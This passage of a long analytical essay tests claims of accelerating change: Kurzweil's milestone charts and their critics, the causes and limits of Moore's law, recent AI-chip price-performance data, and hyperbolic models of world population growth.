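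Modis pooled the dates by sorting them into periods that grow longer toward the past. He chose the lengths so that each period contained one cluster, and made the peak of each cluster a "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28. Periods of this kind tend to space the milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale, which is the pattern in question. But he says he first saw the clusters on ordinary linear graphs, and the separate lists show much the same trend before pooling.

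Many dates differ between the lists. Dates for the control of fire range from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago, and writing appears at 40,000 years ago in one list but at about 5,000 in others. Errors of this size barely show on a chart that spans ten orders of magnitude.

The authors' aims matter more. Only Boyer and Modis tried to name the most significant milestones in the whole history of the universe. The others were outlining a subject, and most stopped long before the present. Apart from Modis, only Sagan covered the twentieth century, and he put all of it into a single entry. The last three milestones, dated 100, 50 and 5 years before 2000, therefore come almost entirely from Modis's list, and any forecast depends heavily on them.

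Sagan's list also shows how a format can determine the spacing of events. His calendar fits the history of the universe into one year, so a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. Between 570 million and 41 million years ago, he lists 14 events about 40 million years apart, or one a day. For the last 4,800 years, he lists 11 events about 480 years apart, or one a second. The pace is steady within each stretch, so much of the acceleration comes from Sagan's switch from days to seconds.

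In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) objects to Kurzweil's use of the data. He says that two of the lists were not independent, that Modis himself had supplied the dates for Boyer's list, and that one list was a biology professor's class assignment from the internet. Kurzweil also counted the average of thirteen lists as another list, then claimed fifteen independent sources. These criticisms are fair, but they also apply to Modis's own forecasts.

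### A steady history that seems to speed up

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber finds the same pattern. He lists turning points at which the time left until 2040 halves from one to the next, from the spread of modern humans about 41,000 years before that date to the personal computer. He then warns readers to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963 and would like to see the end point, which might lead him to notice the events that fit and ignore the rest.

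Schmidhuber suggests that such lists may reflect how people remember the past. Perhaps a person, or a society with its history books, gives equal space to the last 50 years, the 100 years before that and the 200 years before that. People in any period would then see important events speeding up toward their own present, regardless of the actual pace.

Suppose a town has one event every year for 2,000 years, all equally important. A chronicler writing in the year 2000 keeps only a few, one from each stretch of the past, with each stretch about twice as long as the one after it.

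| Date of event | Years before 2000 | Years until the next event on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 570 |
| 1570 | 430 | 220 |
| 1790 | 210 | 120 |
| 1910 | 90 | 45 |
| 1955 | 45 | 25 |
| 1980 | 20 | 11 |
| 1991 | 9 | 5 |
| 1996 | 4 | 2 |
| 1998 | 2 | none yet |

Every gap is between 50 and 57 percent of the time before 2000. If one quantity is a fixed fraction of another, their logarithms differ by a constant, so the chronicler's points form a straight line on a log-log chart. The town's history never sped up, even though the line seems to show events coming hundreds of times faster than they once did.

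The canonical milestones follow much the same pattern. The time from each milestone to the next averages 54 percent of the time from that milestone to 2000, with individual figures ranging from 34 to 90 percent.

A chronicler in 1500 would have produced the same table with every date 500 years earlier, and the events would have seemed to converge on 1500. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who notes that Western printing began around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later and the Reformation began 24 years after that. This historian would expect history to converge around 1540. Kurzweil's lists may reflect the same illusion, because people from roughly his own time compiled all of them.

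In 1909, Henry Adams applied his law of acceleration to human history and got two dates, 2025 and 1921, the second of which was only twelve years away.

Change may still have accelerated. Archaeologists have found that stone hand axes changed little over more than a million years, and selective memory can't explain that, because the axes survive. Few people would deny that technology changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age. But the chart can't show how much faster, or whether the pace rose during the last century, because selective memory could produce the same line.

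### A new invention every week

The blogger Kevin Drum agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines but was bothered that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he extended the chart's line to the present and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart.

The invented chronicle explains his result. If each gap is about half the time before the present, then the gap must have been about two weeks a month ago and half a day yesterday. The line reaches zero at the present because the chart measures time backwards from the present.

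Kurzweil emailed a reply, which Drum added to the post. He raised the objection about the logarithmic time axis that he later repeated to Kelly, and said the chart is meant only to show that change has accelerated in the past. For a trend that a forecaster could extend, he pointed to another chart, which shows how quickly people adopted inventions from the telephone to the cell phone.

He is right about the mathematics, but by his own account the "Countdown to Singularity" chart can't be used to predict when the Singularity will arrive. It can only support the claim that change has accelerated, and selective memory puts that claim in doubt. The adoption chart avoids part of this problem, since anyone can measure how long a product took to reach a given share of households. But it covers only a few inventions over little more than a century.

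### Did the milestones stop coming?

Modis used the same data to argue that change is about to slow down. He assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, then

complexity added = constant ÷ years until the next milestone

This isn't a separate measurement of complexity. A milestone counts as adding more complexity simply because the next one on the list follows sooner.

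Modis then fitted two curves to these values. In the first, the complexity added grows exponentially, by a factor of about 2.1 with each milestone. The second is bell-shaped and describes the rate of growth along a logistic curve. He reported a confidence level of 70 percent for the logistic and 30 percent for the exponential. These figures measure how easily random error could explain the mismatch between each curve and the data, not the probability that the curve is right, and at 30 percent the exponential is still an acceptable fit. The two curves differ clearly only at the last few milestones, which are mostly his own, and he had to assign their margins of error arbitrarily. In 2006 he wrote that there were too many uncertainties "to take these fits seriously".

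On the logistic curve, complexity grew fastest around 1990, and the next three milestones would come around 2038, 2083 and 2152. On the exponential curve, the next gap between milestones would be 13.4 years, followed by 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, adding up to about 25 years, after which there would be no more milestones. Modis thought this absurd and took it as a further reason to prefer the logistic.

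Calling Modis's curve "exponential" is misleading because it is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. In calendar time it is hyperbolic, like Yudkowsky's series of AI researchers, and reaches infinity around 2020.

Modis (2020) checked the forecasts in an update to the 2002 paper. The exponential predicted that the next milestones after the internet (1995) would come in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none of them. The logistic predicted the next one around 2033, and he thought it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He concluded that there was no need for a Singularity.

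This is a real test, since Modis had published the gaps in 2002, but he also judged the result. He had never defined what counts as a milestone, and he already had a theory that predicted none before the 2030s. A supporter of the exponential could have proposed the smartphone for 2008, when Apple opened its App Store, and gene editing or deep learning for 2015. Modis had also been less strict before, when he accepted the internet as a milestone at about five years old and combined it with the sequencing of the human genome, which scientists had not finished in 1995.

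Modis's later work shows how much his forecasts depend on how he counts milestones. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats AI as a milestone about as important as the internet. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) dates it to 2023, combines it with big data and social media, and includes it in a new list of 14 milestones that begins with the domestication of fire. Modis now expects the next cluster, including bioengineering and nanotechnology, around 2050. In 2020, he had included AI in the cluster due around 2033. He has since made AI a separate milestone, ten years earlier than that, and expects the rest of the cluster about 17 years later.

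If we accept the new date, 28 years passed between the internet and AI. The exponential had predicted 13.4 years and the logistic 38, so the logistic was slightly closer. The two previous gaps on the new list were both 46 years. The latest gap is the shortest so far, which does not suggest a slowdown. Modis puts the peak at about the present, so the slowdown is still a forecast.

The test does count against the literal exponential, which required infinitely many milestones by 2020. But Kurzweil doesn't rely on that curve, and his paradigm-shift rate doubles only every ten years. If the rate in 1995 was one milestone every 45 years, as the previous gap suggests, the next three would come around 2015, 2024 and 2029. Two clear milestones by 2026 would match this forecast, while only one would fall short of it. To settle how many there have been, people would have to agree on what counts as a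 milestone before they look at the dates.

### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev took the milestones more literally than Kurzweil did. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, divides one by the length of each gap to get a rate of milestones per year. He then looks for the curve that fits best, and finds

rate = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

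This is a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity in 2029. It gives about one milestone per thousand years at the beginning of the Common Era and one per century around 1829. The fit has an R² of 0.9989, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Korotayev finds it strange that Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential when his book shows a hyperbola a few pages later. On this hyperbola, the rate takes 1,000 years to double around the year 29, 100 years around 1829 and 10 years around 2009. Kurzweil's ten-year doubling time is thus right only around 2009, and his milestones don't support the steady exponential growth he derives from them.

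Korotayev then applies the same method to a list by the physicist Alexander Panov, who worked in Moscow, mostly from Russian sources. Panov's list shares no references with Modis's. It has 20 entries instead of 27, and for long stretches the two lists hardly match. But the best curve for Panov's list is almost the same as for Modis's, with a constant of 1.886, a singularity in 2027 and an R² of 0.9991. Korotayev says he had serious doubts about how both men chose and dated their events, and began to take the lists seriously only when he saw how closely the results agreed.

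The agreement is good evidence that neither man invented the pattern. It is weaker evidence that the pattern reflects history rather than memory, since both men were looking back from about the year 2000. In the equation, each gap is about half the time left before 2029, which is nearly the rule the town's chronicler followed. The constant depends on how many events the compiler keeps. If the chronicler had kept one event from every tenfold stretch of time, the constant would have been about 1.1.

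The high R² is also very weak evidence for the date. The gaps range from 45 years to 6 billion, so a curve can miss individual gaps by a third or more and still have an R² close to 1. The same milestones give an R² of about 0.999 if the singularity is placed in 2000 instead of 2029, and about 0.998 if it is placed in 2100. Panov himself used a different method on his list and got 2004. Modis warned in 2006 that a high R² doesn't show that a curve is the right one, though his 2026 paper cites an R² of 0.980 to support his own curve.

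Korotayev interprets 2029 as a sign of a turning point, after which change will slow down over the long run, rather than as the date of an explosion. He believes the slowdown began some decades ago, mainly by analogy with world population, which followed a similar hyperbola until the early 1970s and then fell below it. The analogy shows that a hyperbolic trend can end before its singularity without an explosion. But the milestones alone support neither a slowdown nor an explosion, because the hyperbola only rises until it reaches the singularity, where it is undefined.

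Starting from the internet in 1995, the equation predicts that the next four milestones would fall in 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026, but Modis has counted only one in that period.

### Innovations per person

Counting thousands of innovations instead of a few dozen milestones reduces the influence of any single choice of event. The physicist Jonathan Huebner did this with a published history of science and technology. According to Reason (2005), he used 7,200 events since the end of the Dark Ages. He divided the number of events in each period by the world's population, and expected this rate to rise. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) reports that it peaked in 1873 and then fell. Huebner estimated that technology had already reached 85 percent of its economic limit, and would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038.

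He also divided the number of patents granted in the United States in each decade by the country's population. This measure peaked in 1915 and had halved by 1985. But by 1999 it was back to 75 percent of the peak, which doesn't look like a steady approach to a limit. Patents are also a rough guide, because patent laws changed a great deal over the period, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out.

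Reason calls the list of events subjective. A defender of Kurzweil could say the same, but the objection applies at least as much to a list of 28 milestones. Huebner's counts have some support. The Adam Smith Institute cites a 2012 comparison by a researcher named Woodley, who found a correlation of 0.865 with the figures in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. This suggests that historians broadly agree about which periods were inventive, but it can't confirm a recent decline, because Murray's survey ends in 1950. Historians may also need decades to recognize an important innovation, which would make any recent period look less inventive than it was, the opposite of the bias Schmidhuber described.

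Even if Huebner's figures are right, they don't directly contradict Kurzweil, because they measure innovations per person, while the speed of technological change depends on the total. The world's population grew from about 1.4 billion in 1873 to about 6 billion in 2000, so if each person produced half as many innovations, the world would still produce about twice as many. But Huebner's result is a problem for Kurzweil's explanation. If better tools make innovators more productive, innovations per person should rise, unless the remaining problems are getting harder at least as quickly.

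Dividing by world population may also exaggerate the decline. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the time and place of innovations from Wikipedia articles, and found that a single continent or a few countries produced over half of the world's innovations through much of history. When population grows fastest in countries that produce few of the recorded innovations, the world average falls even if inventors everywhere are as productive as before.

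## What has driven the growth of computing power?

Computing offers the best evidence for Kurzweil's law. Buyers and engineers recorded what machines cost and how fast they ran, so nobody has to decide which events were important. Engineers and economists have also studied the industry closely enough to ask how growth would have differed if one of its causes had changed.

### What Moore counted

Moore's law began in 1965 as a calculation about cost by Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild. A simple chip cost nearly the same to make however many components it held, so adding components lowered the average cost of each. But more complicated chips were more often faulty, and past a certain point the waste outweighed the saving. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) traces how Moore used this reasoning. Moore estimated that the chip with the lowest cost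 per component held about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965, and would hold 1,000 by 1970. The number on actual chips had roughly doubled every year since 1959, and at that pace it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* explains that defects take up space, so a flaw that ruins one transistor often ruins its neighbor too. Two transistors side by side therefore carry about the same risk as one. Skeptics had mistakenly treated each failure as independent, calculating that if nine transistors in ten work, only 43 percent of chips with eight transistors will work.

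In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, broke down the growth in components per chip into its causes. The most complex chips were about 20 times larger than in 1959, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, which together gave a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining hundredfold to "circuit and device cleverness", such as better ways of isolating components and laying out circuits. He thought engineers had nearly exhausted that cleverness, so he predicted that by the end of the decade the number of components would double only every two years, a slowdown that the curve alone gave no reason to expect. Over ten years, the new rate meant a 32-fold increase instead of the thousandfold increase from doubling every year.

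Moore used a generous component count in his calculation. As Tuomi points out, his example was a memory chip with 16,384 bits, which he plotted at about 32,000 components on his graph but counted as 64,000 in the calculation. If the count is 32,000, cleverness accounts for a factor of 50. Intel stopped making the chip within months. But Moore's two-year forecast held up well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, or one doubling every 24 or 25 months.

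### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moore's breakdown describes what engineers changed on the chip, but not how they kept finding improvements for decades. They managed it partly because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the density of transistors now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

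To get this figure, they added up the research spending of Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments, Motorola and more than two dozen other chip firms and equipment makers. For companies with other businesses, they used patents to estimate the share that went to semiconductors. They then divided the total by the wages of highly skilled workers, which converts dollars into an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while density kept growing about 35 percent a year. Growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 7 percent a year.

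The method counts all of this research as work on density, although engineers also tried to make chips faster, more reliable and more energy-efficient. This could exaggerate the decline. Even if three quarters of the research in 2014 but none in 1971 had other aims, the effort per doubling would still have risen more than fourfold.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of growth without the hiring. Density doubled about 21 times over the period, so each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. If the research needed for each doubling depends only on the density already reached, a workforce frozen at its 1971 size would have raised density about a thousandfold by 2014, compared with the actual increase of about three-millionfold. For a fixed workforce, this corresponds to a φ of about 0.8 in the growth equation dx/dt = g·x^φ. Existing technology helped researchers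 find the next improvement, but not enough to keep growth exponential without more people.

In Kurzweil's model with rising expenditure, an 18-fold increase in research would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. The extra money seems instead to have kept the doubling time steady.

Bloom and colleagues also supply the figures on research effort that Hanson asked for in 1998, when he criticized Yudkowsky's series of ever faster AI researchers. They estimate that each doubling takes about 1.14 times as much research as the one before. This factor, r, would have to reach 2 to rule out infinite speed in a finite time. However, r could be higher than they estimate, because their method values the computers that engineers use by their cost rather than by how much of the design work they do.

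### Targets, customers and practice

Randy Isaac of IBM and others in the industry saw Moore's law as a shared target. *Fifty Years of Moore's Law*, by HughPickens.com, quotes the lithography expert Chris Mack, who calls it an "expectation and self-fulfilling prophecy" that engineers kept going for fear of falling behind. The idea makes sense because a new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals, machines and design software at about the same time, and a shared timetable reassures each supplier that the others will be ready. From the 1990s, industry groups published such timetables as formal roadmaps.

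Tuomi rejects the idea that Moore's law drove the technology. He notes that the 2001 international roadmap defined the law as a doubling every 18 months but based its near-term forecasts for microprocessors on a doubling every three years. Over a decade, the first rate gives a hundredfold increase and the second a tenfold one, so it is hard to say which target the industry was supposed to be meeting. Kurzweil also objects, in his 2005 book, that similar trends appear in technologies for which nobody had announced a target, and that price-performance was already improving long before 1965. Although a roadmap can help explain why progress was steady, it can't make an improvement physically possible.

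The role of demand is harder to judge. Moore left it out of his 1965 argument, which Tuomi jokes describes an economy in which "demand is infinite." Tuomi concludes that end users had little influence on the industry for decades, but his own history suggests that customers mattered more than that. In the late 1960s, manufacturers struggled to find products that needed the most complex chips they could make. Large systems called for hundreds of specialized parts, each in batches of 10 to 100, which made design costs ruinous. Calculators and memory chips solved this problem because companies could sell one design in huge numbers. Microprocessors then let manufacturers leave much of the design work to programmers. When memory prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, Intel left the memory business even though it had a leading one-megabit chip ready, because winning a serious share of the market would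 have required $400 million of new facilities. Demand helped determine which chips companies could afford to build, though it may not have set the pace of discovery.

Manufacturers also improve with practice. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. If each doubling of the total number of chips ever made cut their cost by 20 percent, and that total doubled every year, the cost would decline exponentially, halving about every three years. If the total later doubled only every four years, the cost would take more than twelve years to halve. As long as output grows at a steady rate, a price chart can't show whether costs are falling because of learning or following a trend that depends only on the date. Falling costs also increase output, because cheaper chips sell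 in larger numbers.

These causes reinforced one another. Sales paid for research, research made chips cheaper, and cheaper chips attracted new customers. This resembles the feedback Kurzweil describes, but each link could have been weaker, and one of them, the growth of the research workforce, can't outpace economic growth forever.

### Tuomi's critique and Kurzweil's answer

Tuomi argues that Moore's law never accurately described what happened, so there is no point in asking when it will end. Moore first said that the number of components would double every year, and later every two years, but he never said every 18 months, the figure most people quote. Writers then extended the claim from the number of components to the power of processors, then to the power of whole computers, and finally to the price of computing, and each extension needs its own evidence.

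Even the number of transistors grew unevenly. On Intel's microprocessors it doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 of the mid-1980s, and only about every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. The count then jumped when Intel began putting fast memory on the same chip. In 1998 one version of the Celeron went from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within months, mostly through added memory.

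The choice of dates leaves more room for error. Memory chips with 16 kilobits were available in 1976, but Tuomi suggests that 1983 might be a better date if the date should mark when they were cheapest to make. At Moore's later rate of one doubling every two years, that seven-year difference amounts to a factor of about 11. An author who can shift each chip's date by several years can make almost any set of chips appear to follow a regular trend.

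Tuomi applied his criticism directly to Kurzweil in 2003, and Kurzweil published a reply the same year. Kurzweil's case doesn't depend on transistor counts. He had already argued in his 2001 essay that the right measure is speed per unit of cost, because it also captures improvements in how engineers organize a computer, such as letting it start one instruction before it has finished the last. In his 2005 book, he compared the IBM mainframe he had used as a student in 1967 with a notebook computer from 2004. By his figures, the processing speed a dollar bought had doubled about every year and a half.

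Tuomi is right to criticize the popular 18-month version of Moore's law and the loose way people use the evidence, but he doesn't show that the growth was an illusion. A transistor count that rises almost 19,000-fold in 29 years is growing roughly exponentially, even if the doubling time varies between two years and four and a half. That variation matters for predicting when an event decades ahead will happen. Over four decades, a doubling time of one year produces about 100 million times as much growth as a doubling time of three years.

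### What took over from shrinking?

Kurzweil claimed that a new paradigm always arrives in time. The last 25 years provide a test of this claim, because he predicted that three-dimensional circuits would take over from Moore's law by 2019. In 2001 he mentioned several candidates, including carbon nanotubes, and he expected a cubic inch of nanotubes to be a million times more powerful than the human brain.

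Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* estimates the smallest area a transistor can occupy by multiplying the spacing of the wires by the spacing of the transistors' gates. By this measure, transistor density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002. After that, shrinking transistors became harder and brought fewer benefits. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors had also switched faster without making the chip hotter, but that benefit faded, and processor speeds stalled at a few billion cycles a second. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks declared the law over after fifty years.

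Price-performance continued to improve anyway. The research group Epoch AI compares two Nvidia AI processors, the P100 from 2016 and the GB300, which reached the market in 2025. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but performs roughly 200 times as well, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance, a doubling about every 1.7 years.

A breakdown like Moore's divides the improvement into growth in the number of transistors and growth in the performance of each. According to Nvidia's specifications, the number rose about 14-fold, from 15.3 billion in the P100 to 208 billion in the GB300, which spreads them over two large pieces of silicon that work as one. Performance per transistor rose by about the same factor. Much of that second gain came from specialized circuits that perform thousands of a neural network's multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia originally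 developed chips of this kind for video games.

Kurzweil was right that growth would outlast the old method and that parallel processing would be important. But three-dimensional logic did not take over. Manufacturers now stack memory in many layers, while processors still have essentially one layer of transistors. Nanotube computers are not on the market. If any successor counts as the sixth paradigm, the claim predicts only that price-performance will keep improving, and it should be tested by how fast that happens.

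Gains from specialization may also run out, as Moore thought in 1975 that gains from cleverness would. Engineers can only once remove the parts of a processor that neural networks don't need. Shortening numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 reduces the resources each operation needs, but the numbers can't get much shorter than 4 bits.

### Kurzweil's formula and the chips on sale

Kurzweil's formula, fitted to twentieth-century machines, predicts that $1,000 would buy 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000. A typical $1,000 computer that year ran at somewhat under a billion cycles per second and completed about one or two instructions per cycle, so the formula was too high by a factor of only two or three.

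Comparing this with later hardware requires choosing how precise a calculation has to be, which year's dollars to use, and how to treat Kurzweil's allowance for neural calculations.

Epoch AI measures chip performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number. In 2025 dollars, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. Dividing by 8 gives approximate figures for 8-bit operations, which Epoch AI says AI companies now use widely to train and run models. Kurzweil's formula uses constant dollars. If he meant year-2000 dollars, his $1,000 was equivalent to about $1,880 at the end of 2025.

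| 8-bit operations per second for $1,000 in 2000 prices | Early 2023 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Average AI chip sold | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Formula divided by hardware | about 80 | about 330 |

Neither a different precision nor a different chip closes the gap. Counting 16-bit operations would roughly double it, and counting 4-bit operations, on the chips that can do them, would roughly halve it. Google's TPU v6e offers the most performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data, but the formula's figure for the start of 2026 is still about 130 times too high for it, even at the price Google pays its suppliers. The comparison also favors Kurzweil because it leaves out the price of the rest of the computer, uses theoretical peak speeds, and follows chip makers in counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, although one connection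 in a neural network needs both.

Kurzweil also made an allowance for neural calculations, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary processor's. The fairest reading is that AI chips already perform those cheaper calculations, so the table compares them with the formula directly. A defender could instead treat AI chips as ordinary processors and multiply their performance by 100, which would put the hardware of 2023 slightly above the curve and that of late 2025 at about a third of it. But this would credit Kurzweil with a further discount on chips that engineers have already specialized for neural networks. He had in mind analog circuits, somewhat like neurons, and nobody sells such circuits at anything like that price.

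The growth rate is a cleaner test than the level because these choices have little effect on it. From 2023 to 2026, Kurzweil's formula doubles every 11 months. Epoch AI finds growth of 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. Since 2000, the formula predicts about 25 doublings. The hardware in the table is about 17 doublings above the formula's value for 2000, or one doubling every year and a half.

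Price-performance has therefore kept growing exponentially, but its doubling time has not kept shrinking. If growth continues at the rate since 2023, $1,000 in 2000 prices will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for one human brain, in about 2034 instead of 2023. The sixteen-month doubling time in his 2024 book fits this record much better than the formula does.

Three years is a short period for measuring price-performance, which improves in jumps. It rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Peak arithmetic speed may also understate the progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. If the newer chips cost no more per operation, hardware improved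 faster per dollar at running agents than at raw calculation. One such year doesn't make up for two decades of lagging growth, but it shows that the rate of improvement depends on what the computer is used for.

### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets?

Kurzweil's formula describes how much computing a fixed sum buys. The total amount of computing also depends on how much people spend, and reports about the growth of AI often combine the two. Epoch AI's price data includes quarterly sales, which make it possible to separate them.

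| Period | Spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 4.1 times | 0.98 times | 4.0 times |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 3.6 times |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 1.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Whole period | 16 times | 2.5 times | 40 times |

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about fortyfold in less than three years. Performance per dollar improved by a factor of 2.5 and spending grew by a factor of 16, so spending accounts for three quarters of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

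Since 2023, growth in computing power has depended less on rising spending and more on better chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. (The table gives somewhat higher rates for 2024 and 2025 because the two series count operations differently and cover different periods.) These rates are a poor measure of technological progress because they also reflect spending. Spending surged in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT, but a dollar bought slightly less performance at the end of that year than at the beginning. Since then, spending has grown more slowly and chips have improved faster.

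Growth may have slowed further since then, but Epoch AI does not find the evidence statistically significant and says any slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Training the largest AI models follows the same pattern. The computing power used for training has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost has grown 3.5-fold. Computing power per dollar has therefore grown about 40 percent a year, close to the 49 percent in the chip data.

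Spending on computing could continue to rise quickly for some time. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep expanding at the same pace.

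If spending stopped growing but chips kept improving at the rate since 2023, the computing power sold each quarter would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months. Even that rate partly reflects business conditions. Nvidia charges a high margin, and Epoch AI estimates that Google gets its TPU v6e for about two fifths of what Nvidia's customers pay for the same performance on a GB300. Stronger competition could lower Nvidia's prices and improve price-performance without any improvement in chip design.

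## Has long-run growth been faster than exponential?

Computing's doubling time shrank for much of the twentieth century and then stopped shrinking. The records of world population and economic output go back much further, and over that time their doubling times fell from thousands of years to decades. Some curves that researchers have fitted to these records have a mathematical singularity, meaning that they go to infinity at a specific date.

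### Friday, 13 November 2026

The most famous of these dates comes from Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that this formula fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day, which was Heinz von Foerster's birthday, was a joke.

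Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, because animals compete for food and space. The three researchers argued that people are different because they can communicate and so form coalitions against nature. In their view, a larger coalition copes better with hazards and raises living standards, so the growth rate should rise with the number of people. In the fitted formula, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, which means an exponent φ of about 2 in the general growth equation.

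As a check, they asked what earlier rulers could have predicted from the evidence available in their day. By their calculation, Charlemagne would have got the date right to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But when run backwards, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

According to TIME, von Foerster did not really believe that population would become infinite. He wanted governments to hold population steady, and the paper proposes a "peoplo-stat" that would keep the average family at just above two children.

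The table compares the formula with population figures from Worldometer's *World population*, which follows United Nations estimates.

| 1 July | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth rate | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% | 1.3% |
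| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 16% | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 72% | 0.85% |

Researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). There were about 8.3 billion people, and Statistics Times' *World population* puts growth for the year at 0.83 percent. Even if the singularity is moved five and a half years later, to the end of its margin of error, the formula still gives about 31 billion people for the middle of 2026.

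For three decades, though, the forecast looked too cautious. Population fell behind the formula around 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, cited in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). Stuart Umpleby's website lists a 1987 follow-up article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Yet the growth rate had peaked in 1963, three years after the original paper, and by the late 1970s it was below the rate in the formula. A population can stay close to a hyperbola long after the acceleration has ended. The growth rate is therefore a better test for superexponential growth, and in this case it showed the slowdown more than fifteen years before population size did.

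### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a more precise mechanism, in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990*. Sandberg sets out a version of the model. Let Y be output, A the level of technology, L the number of people, and α a number between 0 and 1. Leaving out a constant, output is

Y = (AL)^(1−α)

The exponent is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. If α is 0.5, twice as many people on the same land produce only about 41 percent more, so each person is poorer.

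The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When people have more than they need to subsist, more of their children survive, and the population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. Better technology therefore increases the population without lastingly raising income per person. With α at 0.5, doubling the level of technology doubles the number of people the land can feed.

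The third assumption concerns ideas. Each person has the same chance of thinking of something useful, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of A = BL

where B is a constant. Putting the three together gives

growth rate of L = B × (1 − α)/α × L

This is von Foerster's result, a growth rate proportional to population, and it leads to a singularity for the same reason.

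Kremer's mechanism also doesn't need the exact proportion that Kurzweil's does. Even if existing ideas help people only a little in finding new ones, a population that grows in step with technology can compensate and still produce a singularity, as machine researchers did in the earlier variation on Jones's model.

Kremer tested the model against a million years of world population data and found that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the population until the 1960s. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people have more ideas, the largest region should have ended up with the best technology and the densest population. By 1500 the Old World had about five people per square kilometer, the Americas about 0.4, and Australia, where everyone still lived by hunting and gathering, about 0.03. Tasmania had simpler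 tools than Australia, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

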